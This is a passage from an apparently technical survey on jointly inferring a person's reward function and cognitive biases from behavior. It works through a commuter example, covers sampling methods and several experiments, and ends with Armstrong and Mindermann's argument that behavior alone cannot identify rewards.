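Averaging the two rational rows gives that type's marginal likelihood, 0.00111. The biased type's is 0.00168. In general,

posterior odds of two types = prior odds × ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

The ratio here is 1.52, so with equal priors the biased type has a posterior probability of 0.60. The probability that the commuter prefers the donut is also 0.60, but only because two of the four hypotheses happen to fit equally well.

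Bayesian model averaging uses these probabilities as weights. The rational type implies a 0.98 probability that the commuter prefers the donut, the biased type implies 0.35, and the weighted average is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.35 ≈ 0.60. An observer who kept only the more probable type would conclude that the commuter probably prefers the dinner. Choosing the most probable type before inferring the reward can therefore reverse the conclusion about what the commuter prefers, even when the evidence for that type is weak.

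The marginal likelihood is an average over the prior, so a type scores badly if it explains the data only for a narrow range of rewards. Suppose that one evening the commuter reserves a table at the café, at no cost, forty minutes before reaching the donut shop, and then buys a donut anyway. A noise-free rational person would never do this. A noise-free naive discounter with k = 2 would do it only if v is between 1.4 and 3. At the time of the reservation the donut is worth 1/5 and the dinner v/7, so v must be above 1.4. At the shop door the donut is worth 1 and the dinner v/3, so v must be below 3. If the prior on v is uniform from 0 to 10, the marginal likelihood of the naive type is therefore 0.16. Someone who chose at random both times would do the same thing with probability 0.25, so the random type scores higher, even though the naive type predicts both choices with certainty when v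 is between 1.4 and 3.

This changes if the same thing happens the next evening. The random type's marginal likelihood falls to 0.0625, while the naive type's stays at 0.16 because the same values of v explain both evenings. A narrower prior range would also help the naive type. With v uniform from 0 to 4, its marginal likelihood is 0.40 from the start.

Evans and colleagues saw this effect when they computed the marginal likelihood of Alice's walk to the second donut branch under several explanations. The walk was less likely under naive discounting than under either a false belief about which shops were open or a simple preference for one donut branch over the other. A naive Alice would take this walk only if she valued the café more than the donut, but not too much more. An observer who thinks this penalty is unfair to naive discounting, because people often give in to temptation, can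 openly give the type a higher prior probability or use a prior on rewards that favors options close in value.

### Enumeration and probabilistic programs

The commuter's posterior took four rows of arithmetic. Evans and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale, replacing each continuous quantity with a grid of values and going through every combination. The result is exact except for the error from the grid's spacing. The computation is feasible on a small map because dynamic programming stores the value of each situation at each delay, so the program computes each value only once per hypothesis.

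They wrote the model in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. The program describes how a person makes choices, and WebPPL infers which inputs could have led to the observed choices. The program has two short functions that call each other, one for each line of the recursion given earlier. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay that one function passes to the other, so changing that argument changes the bias type. A researcher can therefore add a bias by editing the description of the person, without deriving a new inference algorithm.

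This inference is slow because the observer reasons about a person who reasons about their own future choices, and the number of cases multiplies at each level. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, address this with a language called memo, which turns such models into operations on large arrays of numbers that a graphics processor can run in parallel. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, some models ran at least 3,000 times faster than with older tools, which sometimes took days to return a result. The language also catches an error that is easy to make in such models, giving one simulated mind information that only another should have.

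Even on faster hardware, enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. The model of Abels and colleagues has eight free parameters, three for preferences and five for behavior, so a grid with 20 values per parameter would have 25.6 billion points.

### Sampling instead of listing

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, avoids listing every hypothesis by taking a random walk through them. In the simplest version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the program starts at one hypothesis, proposes a change and compares the two scores. It moves if the new score is higher. If the new score is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one, and otherwise stays. In the long run, the program visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. To get the posterior for the reward alone, the observer ignores the other components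 of each recorded hypothesis.

From the rational hypothesis with v = 0.5, for example, the program accepts a change to v = 1.5 with probability 0.018 and a change to the biased type, with v still at 0.5, with probability 0.55.

The same example shows how a walk can get stuck. The two leading hypotheses, a rational commuter who prefers the donut and a biased commuter who prefers the dinner, differ in both type and reward. A program that changes only one of these at a time has to pass through a less probable hypothesis to get from one to the other. The easier first step from the rational commuter is the change accepted with probability 0.55, but after 100 evenings with 70 donuts, the program would accept it only about once in 400 attempts. A short run could then return only the explanation it started with.

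Abels and colleagues deal with this by running four walks at once. To help a walk cross from one probable region to another, they propose long jumps based on the distances between the centers of trial walks. Each walk records up to 50,000 hypotheses, and the program is meant to run until the four walks agree by standard checks.

MCMC doesn't need the sum in step 4, because the sum cancels when the program compares two scores. But this means that a walk confined to one bias type doesn't provide that type's marginal likelihood. The observer has to let the walk move between types and count its visits to each, or estimate the marginal likelihoods by some other method.

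### The cost of planning again for every hypothesis

For the commuter, planning takes a single subtraction. In larger problems it usually takes up most of the computing time, and sampling still requires it. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm and several of its successors have to plan at every step of the walk, which can mean thousands of times.

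Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by reversing the calculation. Their program proposes values Q(s, a) for the actions instead of rewards, and then works out the rewards that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Finding R from Q takes one step, whereas finding Q from R means solving the whole planning problem. The program then computes the likelihood from Q and the prior from R, with a correction for the change of variables. On a small grid with 9 states, the time needed for the equivalent of one independent sample fell from 0.86 seconds to 0.20. With 144 states, it fell from 246 seconds to 0.77. Part of this gain comes from a better way of proposing moves, which on its own cut the original method's time to 18 seconds. Both methods produced matching posteriors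 on the smallest grid, where their results were compared.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the method only with the Boltzmann model, though they note that other models of the person would simply change the likelihood. The reversal would work with little change for some biases. For example, if the person plans with wrong transition probabilities, the observer can put those into the formula instead of the true ones. Hyperbolic discounting is harder because the value of the present action depends on how the person values later options at delay 1, which depends on their values at delay 2, and so on. The observer can no longer compute the reward in one step from only the values that guide the present choice.

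Variational inference is faster than MCMC but less flexible. It approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared one such method with MCMC on 100 random grids. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for MCMC and 52% for an earlier variational method. These tests again used a single model of the person. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it would probably approximate the posterior within one bias type better than a joint posterior in which two quite different explanations fit well.

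Some models of human limits also reduce the computation needed. If the model assumes that people plan only a few steps ahead, the inference program needs to plan only that far too. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. The program keeps a set of possible goals, each with a partial plan, and extends the plans only when it observes a new action. This allows it to infer goals from behavior that includes backtracking and irreversible failure. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version of the same idea for an open-ended list of possible goals. Both infer which goal a person is pursuing, a narrower question than how much the person values everything.

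### Three kinds of mixture

A statement such as "the biased type has weight 0.60" can mean three different things, depending on how the model combines the types. The formulas below omit the reward function, which the observer would also average over.

In the calculation so far, the commuter has one type, which never changes, and the observer doesn't know which it is:

P(choices) = Σ over types Y of P(Y) × [product over evenings of P(choice | Y)]

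The weight here describes the observer's uncertainty. As the observer sees more evenings, the weight will normally approach 0 or 1, provided the types predict different behavior.

A population model covers many people, each with a fixed type. The weight π(Y) is the share of people who have type Y:

P(everyone's choices) = product over people of {Σ over types Y of π(Y) × [product over evenings of P(choice | Y)]}

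This share can stay at 0.60 however much data the observer collects, because 60% of the people may really be biased. The observer learns the share from everyone's choices together, then uses it as the prior for each new person. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* uses a general version of this structure, drawing each task's reward and policy from a shared prior and placing a further prior over the shared one. If the observer knew from other commuters that 80% were biased, seven donuts in ten evenings would give a probability of 0.44 that this commuter prefers the donut, instead of 0.60. Treating everyone's choices as one person's would be a mistake, because it would push the observer towards a single type for everyone.

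In the third structure, one person switches between ways of choosing from one decision to the next:

P(choices) = product over evenings of [Σ over modes m of ω(m) × P(choice | m)]

The weight ω(m) is the fraction of decisions that this person makes in mode m, so it too can stay strictly between 0 and 1 however many decisions we observe. The likelihood sums over modes inside the product over decisions, whereas with one fixed type the sum is outside the product.

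An observer needs repeated choices by the same person to tell the fixed-type model from the switching model. Suppose v = 1.5 and both weights are 0.5. Both models give a donut a probability of 0.5 on any one evening, but their predictions differ over ten evenings. Ten donuts in a row have a probability of about 0.022 if the commuter has a fixed but unknown type, and 0.001 if the commuter switches at random every evening. A particular sequence with five donuts and five dinners is about three times as probable under switching.

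Abels and colleagues use switching to represent limited planning. On each decision, the player looks one step ahead with probability ω and to the end of the game otherwise. They also include a discount factor, δ, which reduces the weight of later rewards on every decision. Switching and discounting can produce the same behavior in a single situation. With v = 1.5, a commuter who ignores the dinner on half of all evenings buys a donut with probability 0.57, and so does one who always multiplies the dinner's value by 0.57. If the dinner becomes worth 6, the commuter who switches still buys a donut on 44 evenings in 100, because he ignores the dinner on half of them, while the commuter who discounts buys one on fewer than 1 evening in 100.

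Real people may well combine these structures. The planning budgets that Jacob inferred from behavior correlated with player skill, which suggests lasting differences between people, and with task difficulty, which suggests that the same person plans differently in different situations. A model could include both by giving each person their own ω and drawing these values from a population distribution. Fitting it would require many choices from each of many people, and each sampling step would have to update every person's parameters and the population distribution.

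## What experiments show about inferring the bias along with the reward

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's reward function, so they have to check the results of joint inference against a substitute. They have used other people's opinions, written instructions to language models, simulated people, and points assigned by the experimenter. Some of these substitutes are much better than others.

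### Explaining someone else's walk

Evans and colleagues assumed that most people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar settings. So they showed volunteers the walks through the restaurant grid and compared the volunteers' conclusions with their program's.

In the first experiment, 120 participants saw the agent take an efficient route to the vegetarian café twice, which suggested that it liked the café. They also knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. One group then saw Alice's walk, which ends at the second donut branch, and the other saw Beth's detour. Participants scored four explanations from 1 to 3, all drawn from those people had written most often in a pilot study. They gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. They gave lower scores to wanting a change and liking a long walk.

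This set-up makes temptation easy to think of, because participants already know what the agent likes and can rule out ignorance. The second experiment withheld this information. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. They hadn't seen the earlier walks and didn't know whether the agent was well informed. One donut branch could now be better than the other, and in Beth's case the noodle shop was closed.

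The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. To get comparable numbers from the program, they turned each explanation into a condition on the parameters. For example, "the agent wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open" became the condition that the agent assigned a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open. People's explanations favored false beliefs and preferences over temptation, as did the program's marginal likelihoods under these conditions. The agreement is rough, since there were only four categories and one was "other", but it is some reassurance that adding temptation to the library doesn't make the program infer it everywhere.

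The third experiment is closest to the commuter's problem. Fifty people saw the same agent choose a restaurant three times. It went to the donut store twice and to the café once, and the trip to the café was Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought it did. Without time inconsistency in the model, the program inferred a preference for donuts. It treated the café trip as noise, which also made its predictions of the agent's next choice very uncertain.

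The two percentages measure different things. The 59% is how confident one program was, and the 54% is a share of people, each of whom may have felt quite certain. The reported 95% interval for the participants is ±7 points, so an even split is also compatible with the data. For 50 people giving one answer each, the usual formula would give about ±14. The result still counts against the idea that people simply take whatever someone chooses most often to be what they value most, because about half of the participants did not follow the two-to-one count.

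Evans and colleagues also found that the 0.59 rises as the prior makes high noise less probable. The commuter who reserves a table at the café and then buys a donut shows why. Suppose the dinner's value v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, so the prior probability of preferring the dinner is one half. The library has two types, a noise-free naive discounter with k = 2 and a person who chooses at random. The naive type makes both choices only if v is above 1.4, which has a prior probability of 0.3, while the random type makes them with probability 0.25.

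If the types are equally probable beforehand, the probability that the commuter prefers the dinner is 0.77. If the random type has a prior of only 0.2, the probability rises to 0.91. Random choices give no evidence about preferences, so the more probability the random type receives, the closer the result is to one half.

Because the walks were illustrations on a grid, these experiments can show that joint inference reaches conclusions people find natural, but not that those conclusions are correct. A program whose conclusions match those of human judges will also repeat their mistakes. Evans and colleagues named finding an alternative to human judgment as a priority for later work.

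### Telling a language model what to want

One alternative is to study language models, which can be instructed what to value. In October 2026, Abels and colleagues gave models such instructions, recorded the models' choices in games, and tried to infer the values from those choices. They call their method the Preference-Behavior Model.

The language models were Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, each with roughly 30 billion parameters. They played three games with a scripted partner, for one to five rounds. In each round the player receives ten tokens and chooses a number from 0 to 10:

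- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution to a common project. Each token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, the number is the effort that a player puts into exploiting a shared stock, which collapses if the players take too much.

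The choices also raise or lower an environmental score that doesn't affect anyone's payment. The instructions state the rule the partner follows, which removes one source of false beliefs.

The reward function has four parts:

U = {m × [(1 − g) × own payoff + g × partner's payoff] − q × |difference in payoffs| + e × environmental score} / 10

Here m is the weight on money, g is the share of that weight that goes to the partner, q is the dislike of inequality (negative for someone who likes it) and e is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, q and e must add up to 1, which fixes the scale, as setting the donut's reward to 1 did for the commuter.

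The choice rule combines the behavioral parameters from the previous section and adds one more:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(a | s) + ω × P_one(a | s)] + ε / N

P_full is the Boltzmann probability of an action when the player plans to the end of the game with discount factor δ, and P_one is the probability when the player plans only one round ahead. Both include the habit term b. The new parameter, ε, is the probability of a lapse, in which the player picks one of the N available actions at random. Lapses can explain rare but serious mistakes. If the dinner were worth 6 to a commuter who doesn't discount and has β = 2, the Boltzmann formula would predict that the commuter chooses the donut about once in 22,000 evenings. With ε = 0.1, the predicted rate is 5 evenings in 100.

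The five behavioral parameters (β, δ, ω, b and ε) form one continuous family instead of a list of separate bias types, so inference gives a posterior over the strength of each departure from good planning, without computing weights for bias types. The priors favor good planning, with means of 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for both ω and ε. When the choices are ambiguous, the method therefore tends to explain behavior by preferences rather than biases.

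### How well the estimates matched the instructions

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas. One cares only about its own material outcome, another wants payoffs to be as equal as possible, and another wants them to be as different as possible. The language models read each persona as a written description, but 23 of the 24 correspond to a definite set of weights, which serves as a target. The remaining persona cares about nothing. Each language model played 500 scenarios per game with each persona, and played 100 of these ten times each so that the researchers could see how much its choices varied under identical conditions.

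The correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. These are high, but many of the targets are extreme, and extreme targets are the easiest to tell apart. Averages over personas and language models show where the method does less well:

| Instructed preference | Target | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
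| Partner's share of the weight on money | 0 | 0.05 |
| Partner's share of the weight on money | 1 | 0.93 |
| Dislike of inequality | 1 | 0.98 |
| Liking for inequality, moderate | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| Weight on money, one third | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Weight on money, one half | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Environment only, collective-risk game | 1 | 0.99 |
| Environment only, common-pool game | 1 | 0.42 |

The method clearly separates a selfish persona from a generous one, but its average estimate is almost the same whether the instructions give money a weight of one third or one half. The estimates seem to reflect the instruction to care only about the environment fully in one game, but less than half in another.

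The targets are only a partial check, because a gap between target and estimate can mean either that the inference went wrong or that the language model didn't follow its instructions. To help tell which, the researchers fixed the preferences at their targets, fitted only the behavioral parameters, and compared this fit with the joint fit on scenarios that neither had used. The joint fit predicted better in all three games, on all six measures. So the departures from the targets reflect real regularities in the choices. These regularities may still not be preferences, because a preference parameter can account for a habit or a misunderstanding that the fitted model has no other way to represent.

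Fitting preferences while assuming near-perfect planning also predicted worse than the joint fit on most measures. This is a weak baseline, because fixing β at 10,000 makes any unexpected choice almost impossible under the model, and real choices always include a few. A comparison with the ordinary Boltzmann model, with both the preferences and β fitted to the data, would be more useful. Abels and colleagues do not report one, so we can't tell how much including discounting, short planning, habit and lapses improves predictions over modelling noise alone.

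### From one game to another

A harder test is to take the parameters from one game and predict choices in a different one without refitting. A wrong split between preferences and behavior can fit one game well and then fail in another where planning matters less. Abels and colleagues compared these predictions with those of a near-perfect planner that had the preferences the language models were instructed to have. The transferred parameters generally predicted the chosen action as well as the planner did, or better. They did slightly worse for Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and for Muse's in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool game.

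With all three language models, the collective-risk game was the best source of parameters for predicting the other two games. The researchers suggest this is because it resembles both. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a loss for everyone, as in the common-pool game.

The results were less encouraging when the language models had no persona. The models also took 15 standard choice tests, such as dividing money with a stranger or paying to retire pollution permits. In these tests, all three models gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own, but in every game they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. The difference persisted in the final round, when there is no future to plan for, so limited planning does not seem to explain it. If the same chooser seems to have one reward function in a questionnaire and another in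 a game, no setting of these five parameters will fix a method that assumes a single stable reward function.

Abels and colleagues do not report the simple check of running the inference on choices by simulated players with known values of all eight parameters. Comparing the estimates with those values would show whether the games contain enough information to separate, say, low altruism from heavy discounting, without any doubt about who followed which instruction. The researchers acknowledge that joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

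### Simulated people with known rewards

In earlier work, Chan and colleagues used simulation to study a different question, namely how well an observer with the right or wrong model of simulated people's bias could recover their rewards. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function, so lower is better.

The commuter's ten evenings show how this score works. Suppose that the commuter is in fact biased, with k = 2, and that v is 1.5. After seven donuts and three dinners, the score depends on what the observer assumed:

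| Observer's assumption | Probability of v = 1.5 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| The commuter is rational but noisy | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| No inference, prior only | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Either type, equally probable | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| The commuter is biased | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The observer who assumes noise does far worse than one who ignores the evidence and keeps the prior. The joint observer avoids most of that shortfall, but still does slightly worse than the prior on these ten evenings.

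Chan and colleagues compared right and wrong models of the person on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behavior and computed the posterior exactly, so any errors came from the model of the person, not the computation. Assuming the Boltzmann model with β = 10 for people with other biases harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did when the observer knew about them. Sometimes this assumption left the observer with a worse estimate of the reward than the prior.

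In a small grid world, for example, a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes noisy but farsighted planning concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

The observer's model didn't have to be exact. It could have a wrong parameter or assume the wrong kind of myopia. When the person had a short horizon, an observer who assumed a low discount factor did better than one who assumed noise. Assuming a short horizon also worked better than assuming noise when the person had a low discount factor.

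More surprisingly, a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfect planner if the observer knows the bias. With 30 steps of behavior, this was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. For example, a perfect planner behaves the same whether v is 1.5 or 3, but a Boltzmann commuter with β = 2 buys a donut on about 27 evenings in 100 when v is 1.5 and about 2 in 100 when v is 3.

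The driving example from the section on candidate models, where only a myopic driver's path reveals a taste for speed, gave a similar result. The observer had to choose among four reward functions, and guessing gives a log loss of 1.386. The observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than guessing, when the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, and 0.690 when the driver planned three.

These gains depend on knowing the bias, and Chan and colleagues gave their observer this knowledge. They compared one assumed model with another but never had the observer choose from a library. Their results show how much it matters to assume the right type of bias, but not how often joint inference would identify it.

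### Adjusting only the noise

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much it helps an observer who assumes noise to assume the right amount of it. Their simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colors, and the reward function gave each color a value. The researchers fitted β, which sets the amount of noise, to five responses for each of four known reward functions. They then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward function.

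The experiments measured success by regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. On this scale, 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random. The experiments compared an observer using the fitted β with one using a default β of 1 and one who knew the exact bias.

Fitting β helped when the simulated people were myopic or judged an experience by its best moment. When they had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the last two are hard to distinguish. With other settings of a single bias, regret with the fitted β was often much higher than for the observer who knew the bias.

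Fitting β didn't help when the human was optimistic. The best β for an optimist varied widely between reward functions, so a value learned on known rewards didn't carry over to unknown ones. This makes sense because an optimist distorts probabilities by an amount that depends on the rewards at stake. For very strong optimism or pessimism, the Boltzmann model couldn't match the behavior at all, whatever the reward function.

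A model that fits behavior well doesn't guarantee accurate reward inference either. When the simulated people used a discount factor of 0.1, the best β was stable and the Boltzmann model fitted their behavior closely, so checking only its predictions would not have revealed a problem. But nearly every reward function fitted about equally well, and the inferred rewards were worse than those inferred by the observer who knew about the myopia.

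Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people. The screen showed how many points each color was worth, so the researchers knew which reward function each participant was supposed to pursue. Participants steered through the grid with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and kept moving in the same direction if they were too slow. They also compared pairs of finished routes, with no time limit. For each of five reward functions, the researchers fitted β on data from the other four.

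The fitted β gave significantly better results than the default for steering, where people made many mistakes. It made no significant difference for comparing routes, because people were close to optimal at that. The largest benefit came when the program could choose which kind of response to ask for, since it could ask for comparisons instead when the fitted β showed that someone steered badly. The sample was small, at seven people, and the researchers fitted only the amount of noise, without trying to infer which bias each participant had.

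### Deciding which answers to trust

In 2026 Horter and colleagues gave every answer its own β. They were interested in the comparisons people make when training language models, and in mistakes such as the one in the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible.

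A second language model acts as a judge. For each comparison it estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. On the larger of the two datasets, the researchers then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

The formula works almost like an on/off switch, giving β = 0.95 at D = 0.3 and β = 0.05 at D = 0.5. Answers with a low β have very little effect on the reward function the system learns.

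That dataset contains about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with a sensible answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the sensible answer about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. As with the commuter, every positive β favors whatever the person chooses most often. With β set separately for each answer, the model gave the sensible answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without this training.

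On a smaller dataset, the method reached 49.2%, against 9% to 10% with fixed values. But the test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained language model was not statistically significant.

On the smaller dataset, lowering β for every answer to a question that tends to provoke bias gave 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. Basing β only on the chosen response gave 54.6%. Someone who gets the Linda problem right has resisted a strong temptation to get it wrong, so their answer is especially informative, and lowering β for every answer to that question discards this information.

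This approach differs from joint inference because the information about bias comes from the judge, not from the pattern of choices. It works only as well as the judge does. For the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, training with a separate β for each answer improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labeled examples per bias to correct cases where it systematically mistook the sensible answer for the biased one.

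The questions also have right answers, so the judge can tell that someone has made a mistake about Linda without knowing anything about that person's values. But whether buying a donut is a mistake depends on how much the commuter values the dinner, which the observer is trying to find out. Horter and colleagues recognize that overruling what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

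### People whose true reward is known

None of these experiments infers both the reward and the type of bias for real people and then checks the result against a known reward function. Chan and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the biases that affect people's behavior may also affect what they say about themselves. A researcher could ask people to state their reward functions and test whether an observer can recover them from behavior. If the researcher is wrong about the biases, however, the stated rewards will be wrong too, and the experiment will not reveal the error.

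Assigning rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did, avoids this. Their experiment could be repeated with an observer that has a library of bias types, scoring the observer by the probability it gives to the assigned reward function. This would test some biases well, such as planning only a few steps ahead, but it would probably be less informative about temptation. Participants earned $20 an hour regardless of their points, so it is hard to imagine a yellow tile tempting anyone as a donut might. A study of impatience would need rewards that people want, delivered after real delays, but then the researchers would no longer know exactly how much each participant values them.

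Simulation could fill part of the gap more easily. Researchers could simulate the choices of people drawn at random from the library, compute the joint posterior for each person, and check whether conclusions with a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. If the simulated people come from the same prior that the observer uses, the rules of probability guarantee this agreement, and the experiment only checks the program for errors. To learn more, researchers would have to draw people from a different prior, or give them a bias that is not in the library.

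## Why behavior alone cannot separate reward from bias

Suppose an observer has watched the commuter for so long that they can predict the commuter's choice in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observer still can't work out what the commuter wants without assuming something about how the commuter plans. In statistical terms, the reward function is not identified, meaning that even unlimited behavioral data would not determine it.

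### Any reward function fits any behavior

Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. For example, the commuter who buys a donut every evening may do so regardless of what anything is worth to them, so the dinner could be worth 1.5, 1,000, or −1,000. Behavior therefore rules out no reward functions, although it does rule out planners that would not produce it from any reward function.

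Even when a person acts optimally, their behavior leaves two milder ambiguities. The observer can't tell the scale of the rewards, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the options. It may also be unclear which situation is rewarding, but watching the person in enough different environments can settle that. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce the person's behavior in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

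The ambiguity matters to a program that has to act for the commuter, because a wrong guess can cause a lot of regret (lost reward). Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the program follows, some reward function R gives it at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

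To see why, let R be the reward function that allows the largest regret. The best outcome under R is the worst under its negative, −R, so the program's regret under R is the distance from its result to the best outcome, and its regret under −R is the distance from its result to the worst. These distances add up to the whole range, so at least one is half the range or more. For example, if the donut and the dinner can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A program that chooses by coin toss has an average regret of at most 1, and a program that favors either option can have a higher one.

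One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this part added little to the earlier theorem, because an unknown planner obscures the reward in the same way as an unknown corruption. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the real contribution.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores what the commuter wants sounds contrived, so a natural response is to give simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

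- The commuter wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The commuter wants to do exactly what they do. Every action in the policy has a reward of 1, all other actions have 0, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The commuter hates everything they do. Every action in the policy has a reward of −1, all other actions have 0, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

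The three absurd explanations above are simple because the program for each is at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the behavior. A few extra lines in that shortest program apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more turn the policy into one of the three explanations.

A similar trick reverses the commuter's wants with only two minus signs. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Suppose one explanation is that the commuter values the dinner at 1.5 and the donut at 1, and discounts later rewards. The flipped explanation is that the commuter values them at −1.5 and −1, and works against their own wants as reliably as other people work for theirs.

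Opposite rewards can sometimes explain the same behavior without such a perverse planner. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that he can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, which are in her favor, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, these two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call.

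The length of "a few extra lines" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the explanation we would consider correct, and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the constructions above add at most c to a program's length. They prove that in such a language, the three absurd explanations are at most c longer than the shortest one that fits the behavior, and a flipped explanation's length is within c of the original's. There is no agreed definition of how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable, so this is a matter of judgment.

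The size of c matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. If c is 10 bits, one of two "comparable" explanations could still be about 1,000 times as probable as the other. The same reviewer made a related complaint about the version Armstrong and Mindermann submitted, and asked for an upper limit on the constant. Still, two minus signs shouldn't add more than a few bits. At 3 bits, the observer would give odds of only 8 to 1 against the commuter wanting the reverse of everything, which is weak assurance for a program that is about to act on the answer.

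Other measures of simplicity have much the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that taking running time into account doesn't exclude the commuter who wants nothing, because that explanation runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude it either, since no reward function is simpler than 0 everywhere. Limiting only the complexity of the planner allows the commuter who wants to do exactly what they do. Even if an observer required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, a mixture might still pass, such as a commuter who wants nothing on weekdays and wants to do exactly what they do at weekends.

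### The dispute over the intended explanation

These proofs show that absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. A simplicity prior would favor them over the explanation people would find reasonable only if the reasonable one is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and give informal arguments, but they don't prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full account of human bias must be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to get such differences right in every situation. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed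 about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable explanation would therefore require information that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behavior, without success.

Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his work on AI forecasting, replied that these arguments show only that the reasonable explanation is complex, but the behavior it explains is complex too. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior is a million bits long and works by applying the person's real planner to their real reward function. The absurd explanations all contain the policy, so they would need the same million bits plus a little more. A simplicity prior would then favor the real explanation, if only slightly.

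Kokotajlo added that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could construct absurd alternatives, such as a law that lists everything that happens. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics. He suspected that the reasonable explanation of behavior isn't the simplest, but argued that nobody had shown this.

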